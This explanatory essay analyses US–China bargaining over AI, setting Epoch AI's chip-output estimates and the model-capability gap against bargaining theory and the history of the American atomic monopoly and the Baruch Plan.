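# Bargaining between the United States and China over AI advantages that shift with time

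## What each side holds and how bargaining works

The United States and China are the two leading countries in artificial intelligence (AI), but their strengths differ. American companies design the best AI chips and build the most capable models, the trained systems behind products such as ChatGPT. China has more electricity, installs more factory robots and offers AI companies a very large home market. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, reported that by November 2026 the two governments had held a first dialogue on AI within their trade talks. An agreement could in principle cover how fast companies train new models, the inspection of data centres, or the sale of American chips to Chinese buyers. What either government can ask for depends on what it can offer or withhold and how well it would do without an agreement, both of which change from year to year.

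Chen Jing, vice president of a technology research institute in Beijing, told Global Times that the United States has the advantage in advanced chips, models and capital, while China draws on its market, its industrial system and its range of uses for AI. Available data support much of this. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power in 2026 as the American company Nvidia. The policy researcher Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but argues that power cannot make up for missing chips. Chinese factories also install industrial robots at nine times the American rate, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026).

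| Strength | Who leads | One measure of the lead | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | United States | Huawei's 2026 output of computing power is under 4% of Nvidia's | Epoch AI |
| Electricity | China | Generates about twice as much as the United States | Qian |
| Manufacturing | China | Installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate | The Next Web |

These are rough measures. The chip figure compares two companies and leaves out each country's others. The electricity figure is a national total, most of which goes to industry. Robot installations show how fast factories are automating, which is only part of manufacturing strength. There is also no standard way to compare the value of a power station with that of a chip, so negotiators who wanted to trade one for the other would have to devise one.

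### What an AI chip is

An AI chip is a package of several pieces of silicon. The logic die does the arithmetic. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked layers of memory, sits beside the logic die. It stores data and moves it in and out quickly. If a chip has too little memory, or its memory is too slow, its arithmetic units sit idle. Nvidia's Blackwell chip, for instance, has two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM.

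A process node is a generation of chip-making technology that sets how densely a factory can pack transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. Engineers name nodes in nanometres, and a smaller number means a denser chip. Epoch AI gives about 224 million transistors per square millimetre for the advanced node that Nvidia's newest chips depend on, and 113 million for the best node in mass production in China. A Chinese logic die of the same size therefore holds about half as many transistors.

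Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures them. Huawei designs the Ascend line of AI chips and increasingly relies on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, to produce them. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has only begun to produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in quantity, which limits how many good chips Huawei can finish. American export controls, which ban some sales abroad and require licenses for others, restrict China's purchases of foreign HBM and of the advanced lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Nvidia buys its HBM largely from two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, so the American chip lead depends partly on South Korean companies as well as on TSMC.

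Simple chip counts are misleading because chips differ so much in computing power. Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's speed by that of the H100, an Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022. The H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations a second on eight-bit numbers, a low-precision format common in AI work. Huawei's Ascend 950DT performs about 1,000 trillion, so it counts as half an H100. Epoch expects 1.5 million chips from Huawei in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and 5.9 million from Nvidia, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Nvidia's lead is therefore about four to one in number of chips and about 26 to one in computing power.

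H100-equivalents don't account for memory, the links between chips, or software. Nvidia's software tools are far more mature, which probably makes Huawei's position worse than the figure suggests. Memory has the opposite effect for some work, because Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times faster than Huawei's 950DT in raw arithmetic but has only twice the memory speed. An agreement that set limits in H100-equivalents would inherit these distortions, and each side would know which ones favoured it.

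### How far apart the models are

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models were six to seven months behind American ones in late November 2026, though a chip gap of that size might suggest a lag of many years. The estimate compares GLM-5.3, made by the Chinese company Zhipu, with Claude Opus 5.5, made by the American company Anthropic, and is reported in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* reports that, across dozens of tests, the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. In data that run to the end of 2025, Epoch found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a low of four months and a high of fourteen.

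The gap may have grown since that comparison. On an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the newer Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 and the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47. Tom's Hardware suggests the lag could reach nine months if Chinese companies lose access to rented chips and the outputs of American models.

Other measures show a much closer race. In October 2026 The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* reported a Bloomberg Intelligence finding that the best Chinese model was only 3% behind on LiveBench, a set of test questions, down from about 9% in May. But that 3% is a difference in scores (81.1 against 83.4), and the Chinese model ranked sixth. Gaps are wider on harder tasks. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which the British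 and American government testing bodies had models attack a simulated corporate network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. The testers called their results preliminary and had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. For bargaining, the lag in months is the most useful of these numbers, since it shows roughly how long an American capability stays exclusive.

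A large lead in chips produces only a short lead in models, partly because of how much computing power each advance needs. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that each step up in ability takes a multiple of the computing power that the last step took. If, for illustration, every step needed four times as much, a country with 16 times its rival's computing power would be two steps ahead. 80,000 Hours gives 16 as the ratio between the two countries' total AI computing power. That is lower than the ratio between Nvidia's and Huawei's output for 2026, probably in part because Chinese companies have also bought, smuggled and rented American chips.

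China also keeps up because following costs less than leading. A Chinese company can copy methods that American laboratories have already proved, buy the same training material more cheaply, or train its model on the answers of a stronger one, a practice known as distillation. ChinaTalk estimates that without such help China would be 13 to 14 months behind, about twice the actual lag. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models, though the committee has a political case to make and several Chinese laboratories dispute the charge. ChinaTalk's figure is hypothetical, but if it is roughly right, this help cuts China's lag by about half, and American companies and officials can make it harder to get.

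### Bargaining over a house, and over AI

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Schelling (1956) imagined a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000. Suppose the seller has another offer of $14,000. That offer is the seller's disagreement point, meaning what a party can expect if the two reach no agreement. The buyer's is to keep the money and go without the house. The seller will refuse anything below $14,000 and the buyer anything above $20,000. Between those prices, in Schelling's words, "any point is better for both sides than no agreement at all."

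The sale creates a surplus of $6,000, the difference between what the house is worth to the buyer and what the seller could get elsewhere. The price only determines how they divide it. At $15,000 the seller gains $1,000 and the buyer $5,000; at $19,000 the shares are reversed. Both would rather have either price than no sale, so the logic of the situation does not determine a price, and each knows, as Schelling pointed out, that the other could be pushed a little further.

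An even split, at $17,000, is a reasonable guess. If the rival bidder goes up to $18,000, the range shrinks to between $18,000 and $20,000, and an even split gives $19,000. The seller's better alternative has raised the price by $2,000, even though the house is the same and the buyer wants it as much as before. A party with a better disagreement point can demand more.

Leverage is how much better or worse off one side can make the other by granting or withholding something. If the buyer owns the only lane to the house and can close it to other owners, the rival's $14,000 offer might drop to $10,000. The buyer's leverage is then $4,000, and the price that splits the gain evenly falls from $17,000 to $15,000. An offset is a strength on one side that an agreement counts as balancing a different strength on the other. For example, a buyer who can pay in cash tomorrow may get the house for less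 than a buyer who needs three months to find a loan, because the seller accepts a faster sale in place of some of the money.

Each government's disagreement point is what it would expect without an agreement. The United States would expect to keep its lead in chips and a lead of perhaps half a year in models, with no assurance about what Chinese developers do. China would expect to keep following closely while short of chips. The surplus is whatever both would gain by settling, such as less pressure to rush out systems they haven't properly tested. The United States has leverage through export licences for chips, and China has leverage through access to its market. A treaty could also offset one side's strength against the other's, for example by letting China use its advantage in electricity to build more data centres in return for accepting an American lead in chips.

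Schelling argued that wealth, force and skill are not always advantages in bargaining, and that a party can gain by limiting its own choices. In his example, a buyer makes a binding bet with a third person to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for a house. Any higher price would then cost him more than the house is worth to him. The seller can see this and, if his alternative is $14,000, accepts $16,000. Governments can bind themselves too. Schelling gave the example of an American negotiator who cannot make concessions because Congress has fixed his position by law. The tactic is risky because the other side may do the same. If the seller has meanwhile sworn to take no less than $19,000, there is no sale, and both lose a bargain that each would have accepted.

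An agreement on AI would run for years, like a lease, and the parties' alternatives would change during that time. A landlord who expects a better offer next spring has reason to put off signing, while the tenant has reason to sign now. If they sign now, by spring the landlord will think the rent too low and may look for a way out. For Washington and Beijing, this raises the questions of when each prefers to settle, given how it expects both sides' positions to change, and whether a settlement that balances their strengths at signing would stay balanced.

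## What makes an advantage a wasting one

A wasting advantage is a lead that will be worth less in a negotiation later than it is now, whatever its holder does in the meantime. In the lease example, the tenant's advantage today is that the landlord has few other offers, and nothing the tenant does will make it last until spring. Similarly, the owner of a ticket for tonight's concert might get $80 for it this morning but will get nothing for it tomorrow. A house with a leaking roof also loses value, but it is not a wasting advantage because the owner can mend the roof.

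An advantage is worth as much in a negotiation as the other side would concede to have the holder share it, give it up or leave it unused. It is a wasting advantage if the holder could obtain less for it a year from now than today, even after making the best possible use of the year. Nobody can observe its future value today, so calling an advantage wasting is a forecast, and the two sides may forecast differently. A holder that does not expect its advantage to lose value will see no reason to hurry.

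### Stock, output, lead and leverage

People use "lead" loosely for several quantities that can move in different directions. A country's stock is what it holds on a given date, such as all the AI chips in its data centres. Its output is what it makes in a year. The ratio gap is its output divided by its rival's, and the absolute gap is its output minus its rival's. Leverage also depends on how much the rival needs what the leader can grant or withhold.

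Suppose country A makes medical scanners and country B needs 60 of them a year for its hospitals. A makes 100 in the first year and raises its output by 50 each year. B makes 10 and raises its output by 20 each year, buying the rest from A. Each scanner B needs but cannot get costs it $1 million.

| Year | A's output | B's output | Absolute gap | Ratio gap | Cost to B if A stops selling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
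| 1 | 100 | 10 | 90 | 10 | $50 million |
| 2 | 150 | 30 | 120 | 5 | $30 million |
| 3 | 200 | 50 | 150 | 4 | $10 million |
| 4 | 250 | 70 | 180 | 3.6 | nothing |

By year 4 A's absolute lead has doubled, but the ratio gap has fallen by almost two-thirds, and A has lost its leverage because B can supply its own hospitals.

A lead in stocks changes more slowly than a lead in output. Over the four years A makes 700 scanners and B makes 160, a ratio of 4.4. That is higher than the 3.6 for year 4 alone because the total includes the early years, when B made very few. Figures for AI chips mix the two measures. The 26-to-one ratio between Nvidia and Huawei compares a year's output, while the 16-to-one ratio between American and Chinese computing power compares stocks. The two figures also cover different sets of companies, so comparing them does not show which way the lead is moving.

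A's leverage also depends on what B needs. If B kept opening hospitals and needed 20 more scanners every year, it would be 50 short each year and A would lose no leverage. AI may be closer to this case, since each step up in a model's ability takes several times as much computing power as the last.

Leverage can also fall while the stock stays the same. Acton and Panda (2026) write in *Nuclear Weapons and the Future of American Power* that the power of the American nuclear arsenal will probably erode whatever happens, partly because American commitments to defend allies will lose credibility. Credibility depends on what other governments believe, so a count of warheads would not show the loss.

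A lasting lead can also consist of short-lived advantages. Each new capability in American AI models stays exclusive for only about half a year, but the lead has lasted because American companies keep releasing new models. If the United States agreed to share an existing model, it would therefore give up something that was about to lose its value anyway, whereas agreeing to stop developing new models could end the lead.

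### Leads that are harder to classify

Some advantages are lost only when their holder uses them. An intelligence agency that knows of a flaw in a rival's computer network can break in through it, but the rival will then probably find the flaw and repair it. If the flaw would otherwise stay hidden, the agency can wait as long as it likes, so this is not a wasting advantage. But if the rival replaces its software every two years, the flaw will disappear even if the agency never uses it, so the advantage is a wasting one.

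Withholding something can also wear an advantage away. If A refuses to sell scanners, B has more reason to build its own factories. Selling freely might keep B dependent, in which case A could avoid the loss by selling. But B's engineers might also learn to make scanners by taking A's apart. A would then lose its advantage whether or not it sold, and could only choose the policy that slowed the loss.

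The United States could weaken its chip lead over China either by selling chips to Chinese buyers, which adds to Chinese computing power, or by refusing to, which gives those buyers a reason to pay for domestic chips. The lead is a wasting advantage only if it would shrink even under the best available export policy, so evidence that the present policy is eroding it is not enough to show that it is one.

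Other advantages keep their full yearly value until the rival reaches a certain point, and then lose it at once. Suppose a monopoly brings its holder $10 million a year in concessions, and everyone knows that a rival will break it in four years. Today the holder can offer to give up four years of monopoly, worth $40 million. In a year's time it can offer only three, worth $30 million, so the advantage is wasting from the start even though its yearly value hasn't changed.

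The decline is harder to see if nobody knows when the rival will succeed. Suppose the rival has a one-in-five chance of success at the end of each year. The monopoly will then last five years on average, so it is worth $50 million. A year from now it will be worth nothing if the rival has succeeded and still $50 million if not, because the odds will not have changed. Its expected value next year is four-fifths of $50 million, or $40 million, so it is a wasting advantage. But as long as the monopoly lasts, its holder sees no decline and may conclude that it loses nothing by waiting.

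### The atomic monopoly and the Baruch Plan

Strategists know the term from historian Marc Trachtenberg's article "A 'Wasting Asset'" (*International Security*, 1988/89), about American strategy as the nuclear balance shifted between 1949 and 1954. From 1945 until August 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. Informed people expected this monopoly to end, but most thought it would last longer than it did. When five Yale scholars published *The Absolute Weapon* in 1946, *Time* noted that they considered the United States and the Soviet Union the only countries likely to enter an atomic arms race.

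The United States could use its atomic monopoly as a threat, or it could offer to give it up in return for something. Threats were of little use in the disputes of the time. Defense Priorities' *Grand Strategy* (2025) distinguishes deterrence, which aims to prevent an action, from compellence, which aims to force one. Washington wanted Moscow to loosen its hold on Eastern Europe, which called for compellence, and a threat to destroy Soviet cities over the government of Poland would have been hard to believe. American and British ministers had also publicly denied in November 1945 that the bomb played any part in their diplomacy.

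On 14 June 1946, Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission with the United States' offer to give up its atomic monopoly. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would control atomic energy and inspect nuclear sites. Countries that broke the rules would face sanctions that no member of the Security Council could veto.

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the United States would eliminate its own stockpile only after the authority could ensure that no other country was able to build a bomb. Los Alamos National Laboratory recounts that President Truman refused any agreement that would eliminate American nuclear weapons without guarantees that the Soviet Union could not develop its own.

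The order of the steps was a large part of the difficulty. The Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and end its programme while the United States still had bombs, and then rely on Washington to keep its word. Moscow wanted the weapons banned first. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* traces the Soviet side through cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. In October 1946 Molotov told the UN General Assembly that the plan was meant to preserve the American monopoly. He warned that the other side might answer atomic bombs with atomic bombs, "and perhaps something else."

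After a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation warned that it seemed to oppose the very idea of verification, Stalin approved a proposal in November for permanent international inspection. In the commission's final vote, ten members supported a report containing Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council.

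Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, so without a deal he could expect a Soviet bomb within a few years. The Carnegie Endowment attributes his refusal partly to his unwillingness to accept limits on Soviet sovereignty and partly to the risk of lock-in, in which one side uses a temporary advantage to secure a lasting gain. The plan would have required the Soviet Union to give up for good a weapon it expected to have, in return for the United States giving up a monopoly it expected to lose anyway.

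Andrei Gromyko, who presented the Soviet reply to Baruch, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his. Gromyko was recalling distant events and had defended the Soviet position, but his account fits the timing of the crash programme. If he was right, Washington and Moscow were like a seller who will take no less than $19,000 and a buyer who will pay no more than $16,000. The expected loss of the monopoly gave Washington a reason to settle early, but it did not create terms both governments would accept.

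In 1948 the Soviet Union, which did not yet have an atomic bomb, blockaded the western sectors of Berlin for nearly a year. Njolstad (1994), in *In Search of Superiority*, writes that the crisis showed American military leaders how unprepared they were to use their nuclear monopoly. The United States had about 100 bombs at the end of 1948. A crew of 39 needed more than two days to assemble one, and a civilian agency had custody of the bombs. Truman would not tell his military planners how many there were, and several of their war plans listed far more targets than the country had bombs.

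The historian Holloway adds that a committee of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded in May 1949 that dropping atomic bombs on seventy cities would not be enough to defeat the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union had no atomic bombs then, so the ratio of American to Soviet bombs could not have been higher. The United States still had only modest leverage, because its stock was small and hard to use and its threat was hard to believe.

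### The Soviet test and the talk of preventive war

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in late August 1949. According to *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense* (Wolk, 2000), Defense Secretary Louis Johnson argued that it might have been an accidental laboratory explosion, but Truman accepted the news of the test.

Some Americans had already considered a more drastic use of the monopoly: preventive war, an attack on a rival before it grows stronger. Bargaining theorists trace such wars to the rival's inability to make a believable promise of later restraint. Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, finds that American air planners of the time thought more about winning a war than deterring one, and saw striking first as a great advantage. He quotes one general who advised, "If you want to prevent getting hit, hit."

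Historians disagree about how seriously to take such talk. Trachtenberg came to think that the impulse towards preventive war was much stronger during the Cold War than many scholars had realised. Jervis, Betts and colleagues (2012), reviewing his later book *The Cold War and After* in *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1*, credit him with admitting that his research had changed his mind. But Richard Betts thought him too sympathetic to the logic of preventive war, and Jost Dülffer argued that striking first had been only a secondary option for American presidents before George W. Bush.

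*Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study in the US Defense Department's files, goes further than Dülffer. It names the philosopher Bertrand Russell and Winston Churchill among those who voiced the case for attacking while the monopoly lasted, but concludes that the idea never received serious consideration. It attributes this mainly to a strong American aversion to starting wars, and partly to the diplomat George Kennan's view that Stalin was much less reckless than Hitler. The U.S. Naval Institute (1950) published an article that March whose author also thought civilian leaders were unlikely to ignore the American inhibition against starting a war.

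Part of the disagreement is about whose thinking counts, since officers can discuss an attack at length without any president considering it. Official policy leaned against an attack. Njolstad describes Truman's position as possible first use of nuclear weapons in response to a major Soviet attack, and the general impression was that only a massive assault would qualify. There were also practical objections. If bombing seventy cities would not defeat the Soviet Union, an attack would have started a long war, and even a victorious United States would have had to occupy the country to keep it from resuming work on a bomb.

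### The build-up and what the lead obtained

Truman chose to build more weapons. According to Njolstad, he ordered a substantial increase in bomb material production in the autumn of 1949, soon after the Soviet test, and approved further increases in October 1950 and January 1952. The stockpile grew from about 100 bombs at the end of 1948 to nearly 300 by June 1950 and more than 1,000 by the end of 1952. By then the United States had also tested a thermonuclear device, the forerunner of the far more powerful hydrogen bomb.

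The Soviet arsenal remained much smaller than the American one, and the American lead in number of bombs was growing during the years when, according to Trachtenberg, the American advantage was a wasting asset. But the United States was losing its immunity to nuclear attack. The Soviet test ended the American monopoly immediately, but this immunity wore away gradually. In June 1950 the Soviet Union could reach American targets only by smuggling weapons into harbours or by sending bombers that would not return. American planners nevertheless responded to the test by giving their own bombers a new task, destroying the Soviet forces that could deliver nuclear weapons.

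Historians also disagree about how much the fear of a shrinking lead drove the wider rearmament. *America's Cold Warrior* describes how a team under Paul Nitze, a State Department official, drafted the policy paper NSC-68 from February to April 1950. Njolstad notes that the paper treated clear "preeminence" in nuclear weapons as necessary to American aims in peace and war. Many historians date the rearmament from this paper.

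Ojserkis disagrees in *The United States & the Beginning of the Cold War Arms Race*. He points out that in May 1950 Truman sent Congress the lowest military budget proposed since 1945 and asked whether officials could cut another half a billion dollars. The Korean War began in June, and military budgets nearly tripled within two years. Ojserkis argues that Truman had the decisive influence and was mainly concerned about Soviet conventional strength in Europe.

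Truman's later remarks give Ojserkis some support. In 1953 he told a journalist that without Stalin's decision to allow the invasion of South Korea, the United States would have disarmed as it did after the First World War. The two accounts are easier to reconcile if we separate nuclear production from the rest of the budget. Production rose within months of the Soviet test, but general rearmament began only after war broke out in Korea. Even among officials who agreed that the lead was wasting, the forecast alone did not lead to general rearmament.

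The American nuclear monopoly gained the United States very little in negotiation. Moscow accepted neither international control of atomic energy on American terms nor American wishes for Eastern Europe, and the monopoly did not stop it from blockading Berlin. The monopoly may have done more as a deterrent. Njolstad writes that American officials wanted the bomb to discourage a Soviet attack and to keep up confidence in Western Europe, where Soviet conventional forces were larger. The Soviet Union did not attack Western Europe, but historians disagree about whether the bomb was the reason. Some think nuclear weapons were necessary to the long peace, others think they were essentially irrelevant, and some think the question cannot be answered.

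The end of the American atomic monopoly did not make agreement easier. In January 1950, State Department planners were drafting a new paper on international control of atomic energy. John Hickerson objected in *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State for United Nations Affairs* that the kind of agreement it pointed to would rest largely on Soviet good faith. The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree to limit their long-range nuclear missiles until SALT I in 1972, after the Soviet Union had caught up.

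## Whether the American chip lead is shrinking

The American lead in AI chips is a matter of quantity, unlike the American atomic monopoly, which ended with a single test. The lead will shrink only if Chinese companies raise their output, or improve their chips, faster than Nvidia and its suppliers do. In a report, Epoch AI puts Nvidia's output of computing power in 2026 at 26 times Huawei's and concludes that Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030. Other estimates of Huawei's output that year range from about 250,000 chips to more than five million, mostly because of different assumptions about memory.

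### Counting chips by their memory

Memory has been scarcer in China than logic dies, so Epoch adds up each supply of memory, matches it to the Ascend model that can use it, and converts the finished chips into H100-equivalents.

| Source of memory | Ascend model | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents (rough) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 |
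| Foreign HBM stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 910C | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Chinese-made HBM | 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The chip counts come from Epoch. The last column uses Epoch's conversion, which counts a 950 as half an H100 and the older 910C as about four-fifths. The rows add up to 880,000 H100-equivalents, the total used to calculate the 26-to-one ratio. Even at the upper end of Epoch's margin of error, Huawei's output is only 6% of Nvidia's.

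According to Epoch, Huawei gave the 950PR slower memory because HBM was scarce, so it designed the chip for the first stage of answering a request, when a model reads the user's text. Slower memory affects that stage least because it needs a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory traffic. Huawei keeps the HBM it has for the 950DT, which suits the stage when the model writes its answer.

The smuggling figures are the weakest part of the estimate. Epoch looked at two Samsung distributors that allegedly move high-bandwidth memory to China, treated unusual jumps in their revenue as sales of smuggled memory, and assumed a price of $15 a gigabyte. It calls the result highly speculative.

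In this estimate, foreign memory supplies about two-fifths of Huawei's computing power, and most of that memory came from a stockpile. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) at the research firm SemiAnalysis count 13 million stacks of HBM that reached China, including seven million that Samsung shipped in the month between Washington's announcement of new controls in December 2024 and their enforcement. Huawei also obtained more than 2.9 million logic dies from TSMC, in violation of the controls. Epoch expects the foreign memory stockpile to run out in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on what Chinese companies can make and what smugglers can bring in.

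To see what Huawei could sustain, Epoch built a second model that counts only Chinese-made HBM, leaving out the stockpile, smuggled memory and the slower memory in the 950PR. In this model Huawei makes about 240,000 chips in 2026, and Nvidia's computing output that year is nearly 200 times larger, compared with 26 times in the first model. Epoch's main forecasts for 2028 come from the second model, so comparing its 2028 ratio of about 100 to one with the first model's 26 to one for 2026 would wrongly suggest that the lead was about to quadruple.

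The second model starts from wafers, the silicon discs on which factories make chips. Epoch uses SemiAnalysis's estimate that CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. It assumes Huawei will get 75% of that output in 2026 and 65% in 2028, as other Chinese chip designers take more. It also assumes that finishing a chip takes five months from the start of the wafer, and accounts for the fact that a factory reaching 30,000 wafers a month only in December adds little to that year's output. Together, these two adjustments cut Epoch's 2026 estimate by a factor of four.

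### A smaller memory gap and a larger chip gap

The second model calculates Huawei's output by multiplying its usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by the computing power it packs around each gigabyte. Nvidia's lead is therefore the product of its leads in those two quantities. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, so its output is about 197 times Huawei's. In 2028 it has 11 times as much HBM and 9 times as much computing power per gigabyte, so its output is 99 times Huawei's.

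China's memory makers close most of the memory gap in two years, but the gap in total computing power only halves because Nvidia's chips improve faster than Huawei's. By 2028 Huawei makes just under one million H100-equivalents and Nvidia nearly 100 million. Measured by memory speed instead of arithmetic, the gap is smaller and narrows a little faster, from 71 times to 32 times. That measure suits the many AI tasks that are limited by memory speed.

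Part of the growing chip gap depends on how much memory Nvidia puts on its planned Rubin Ultra chip, which it has not yet made public. Reported figures range from 192 gigabytes to a terabyte, and Epoch assumes 256 gigabytes. With a terabyte on each chip, the same amount of memory would supply about a quarter as many chips as Epoch assumes, and so about a quarter as much computing power. Huawei could also put less memory on each chip, but it would then need more logic dies from SMIC, and the supply of those could become the new limit.

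Since Epoch published its estimates, Huawei has moved up the launch of its next chip, the Ascend 960DT. *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (AsiaOne, 2026) gives the date as the first quarter of 2027, which *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) notes is three quarters ahead of schedule. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026) that the 960 will carry 288 gigabytes of Huawei's own HBM and move data faster than Nvidia's B300.

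Releasing the 960 earlier would add less to Huawei's total computing output than it seems to. Huawei plans for the chip to do twice the arithmetic of the 950, but it will also carry twice the memory of the full-sized 950DT. If memory limits production, Huawei can use the same supply to make either two 950DTs or one 960, with about the same total computing power. Peddie notes that Huawei admits supply cannot keep up.

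Epoch's estimate for 2030 is rough and deliberately uses assumptions generous to China. It assumes that by the end of that year China's factories will start two million wafers of ordinary and high-bandwidth memory a month, against outside estimates of about 1.4 million, and devote 30% of them to high-bandwidth memory. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, which is 12–18% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Huawei's output would be a smaller percentage of Nvidia's in 2030 unless Nvidia's production stopped growing for those two years.

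Smuggling would not close the gap either. Epoch estimated that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2028 as Chinese factories supplied to it, a trade worth more than $40 billion, Huawei's output would rise to about 11% of Nvidia's.

### What SMIC can make without the best machines

A lithography machine uses light to print circuit patterns on a wafer, and shorter wavelengths print finer patterns. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML has developed commercial EUV machines, and export controls keep them out of China. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC uses the previous generation, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. These print features of about 28 nanometres in one exposure, according to *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com, and chipmakers can push them to 7 nanometres by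 exposing the same layer several times. Each extra exposure adds time, cost and a chance of error.

Epoch expects SMIC to stay at the equivalent of 5 to 7 nanometres until at least the end of the decade. SMIC's next process, which Huawei will probably use for the Ascend 970 in 2028, should fit only about 20% more transistors into the same area. Yet Huawei plans for the 970 to do four times as much arithmetic as the 950. Most of the gain would have to come from larger dies or more dies in each package.

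Larger dies are harder to make because one defect can ruin a whole die. In Epoch's example, a defect rate that lets 70% of 137-square-millimetre phone chips work would leave only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies working. That size is close to the largest a factory can print. By the same arithmetic, about 35% of dies would work at 400 square millimetres, the size Huawei chose for the Ascend 950. Its earlier 910C used dies of about 665 square millimetres.

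Huawei's smaller dies are relevant to a disagreement over whether SMIC's newest process, N+3, can make data-centre chips. TechInsights took apart a Huawei phone and concluded in *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) that N+3 works for phone chips but would produce too few usable dies for data centres. According to Epoch, Huawei's Ascend 950 AI chip uses the same process. The 70% figure in Epoch's illustration is an assumption, so it can't settle the dispute, but good yields would have given Huawei less reason to shrink its dies.

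Analysts also disagree about whether SMIC has enough capacity. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimated that it could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres or better by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and that a small share of this would supply more than a million Ascend dies. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, see SMIC's limited capacity as a more immediate problem than chip design. The views differ partly because SemiAnalysis asked what SMIC could make if it gave Huawei's AI chips priority, whereas Liang and Li count fifteen chip companies competing for the same production lines.

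It is unclear from SMIC's results whether logic dies will run short before memory. SMIC ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, according to The Standard's *Chinese chipmaker SMIC increases prices on strong AI demand* (2026), but the growth in shipments came mainly from chips other than processors. If logic dies did run short first, Epoch's figures for 2027 and 2028 would be upper limits on Huawei's output.

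### Larger systems and stacked logic

Huawei is trying to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia's standard rack links 72 chips, which can all exchange data at full speed at once. Huawei's Atlas 950 system, due at the end of 2026, will link up to 8,192. Its network cannot carry full-speed traffic among that many chips at once, so messages between distant chips share links that may be congested.

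Software has to keep heavy data traffic between neighbouring chips, and Huawei's software is years behind Nvidia's. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete the training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips. Larger systems also use more power, though China has more electricity to spare. Epoch thinks Huawei competes best with these larger systems, but it has too little evidence from real use to say how much of the gap they close.

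Huawei's longer-term bet is to stack logic dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Stacking two layers fits more transistors into the same area without a finer manufacturing process. Global Times' *Huawei’s Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced* (2026) gives Huawei's own figure of 53.5% more transistors per unit of area for its first stacked phone chip.

AI chips are much harder to stack than phone chips because they produce far more heat and because both dies in a stack have to work, which is less likely when the dies are large. At the defect rate Epoch assumes, about half of two-layer stacks of phone-sized dies would work, compared with about 1% of stacks of 800-square-millimetre dies. Huawei plans its first stacked Ascend for 2030. Nvidia expects to ship stacked chips in 2028, on a process that packs transistors about twice as densely.

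China can still import most of the machines it needs to bond two layers. Epoch finds that the export controls become a constraint later, when China needs tools to raise yields and to stack three or more layers. Huawei would need those tools to reach its 2031 target of matching the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process.

### Why forecasts of Huawei's output differ

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote in SemiAnalysis that Huawei's output could exceed five million 910C chips in 2026, more than three times Epoch's figure, if Huawei could find HBM for every logic die China could make. Without foreign HBM, they expected enough memory for only 250,000 to 300,000 chips. That is close to the 240,000 in Epoch's second model, but the two estimates are not fully independent because Epoch took CXMT's wafer figures from SemiAnalysis.

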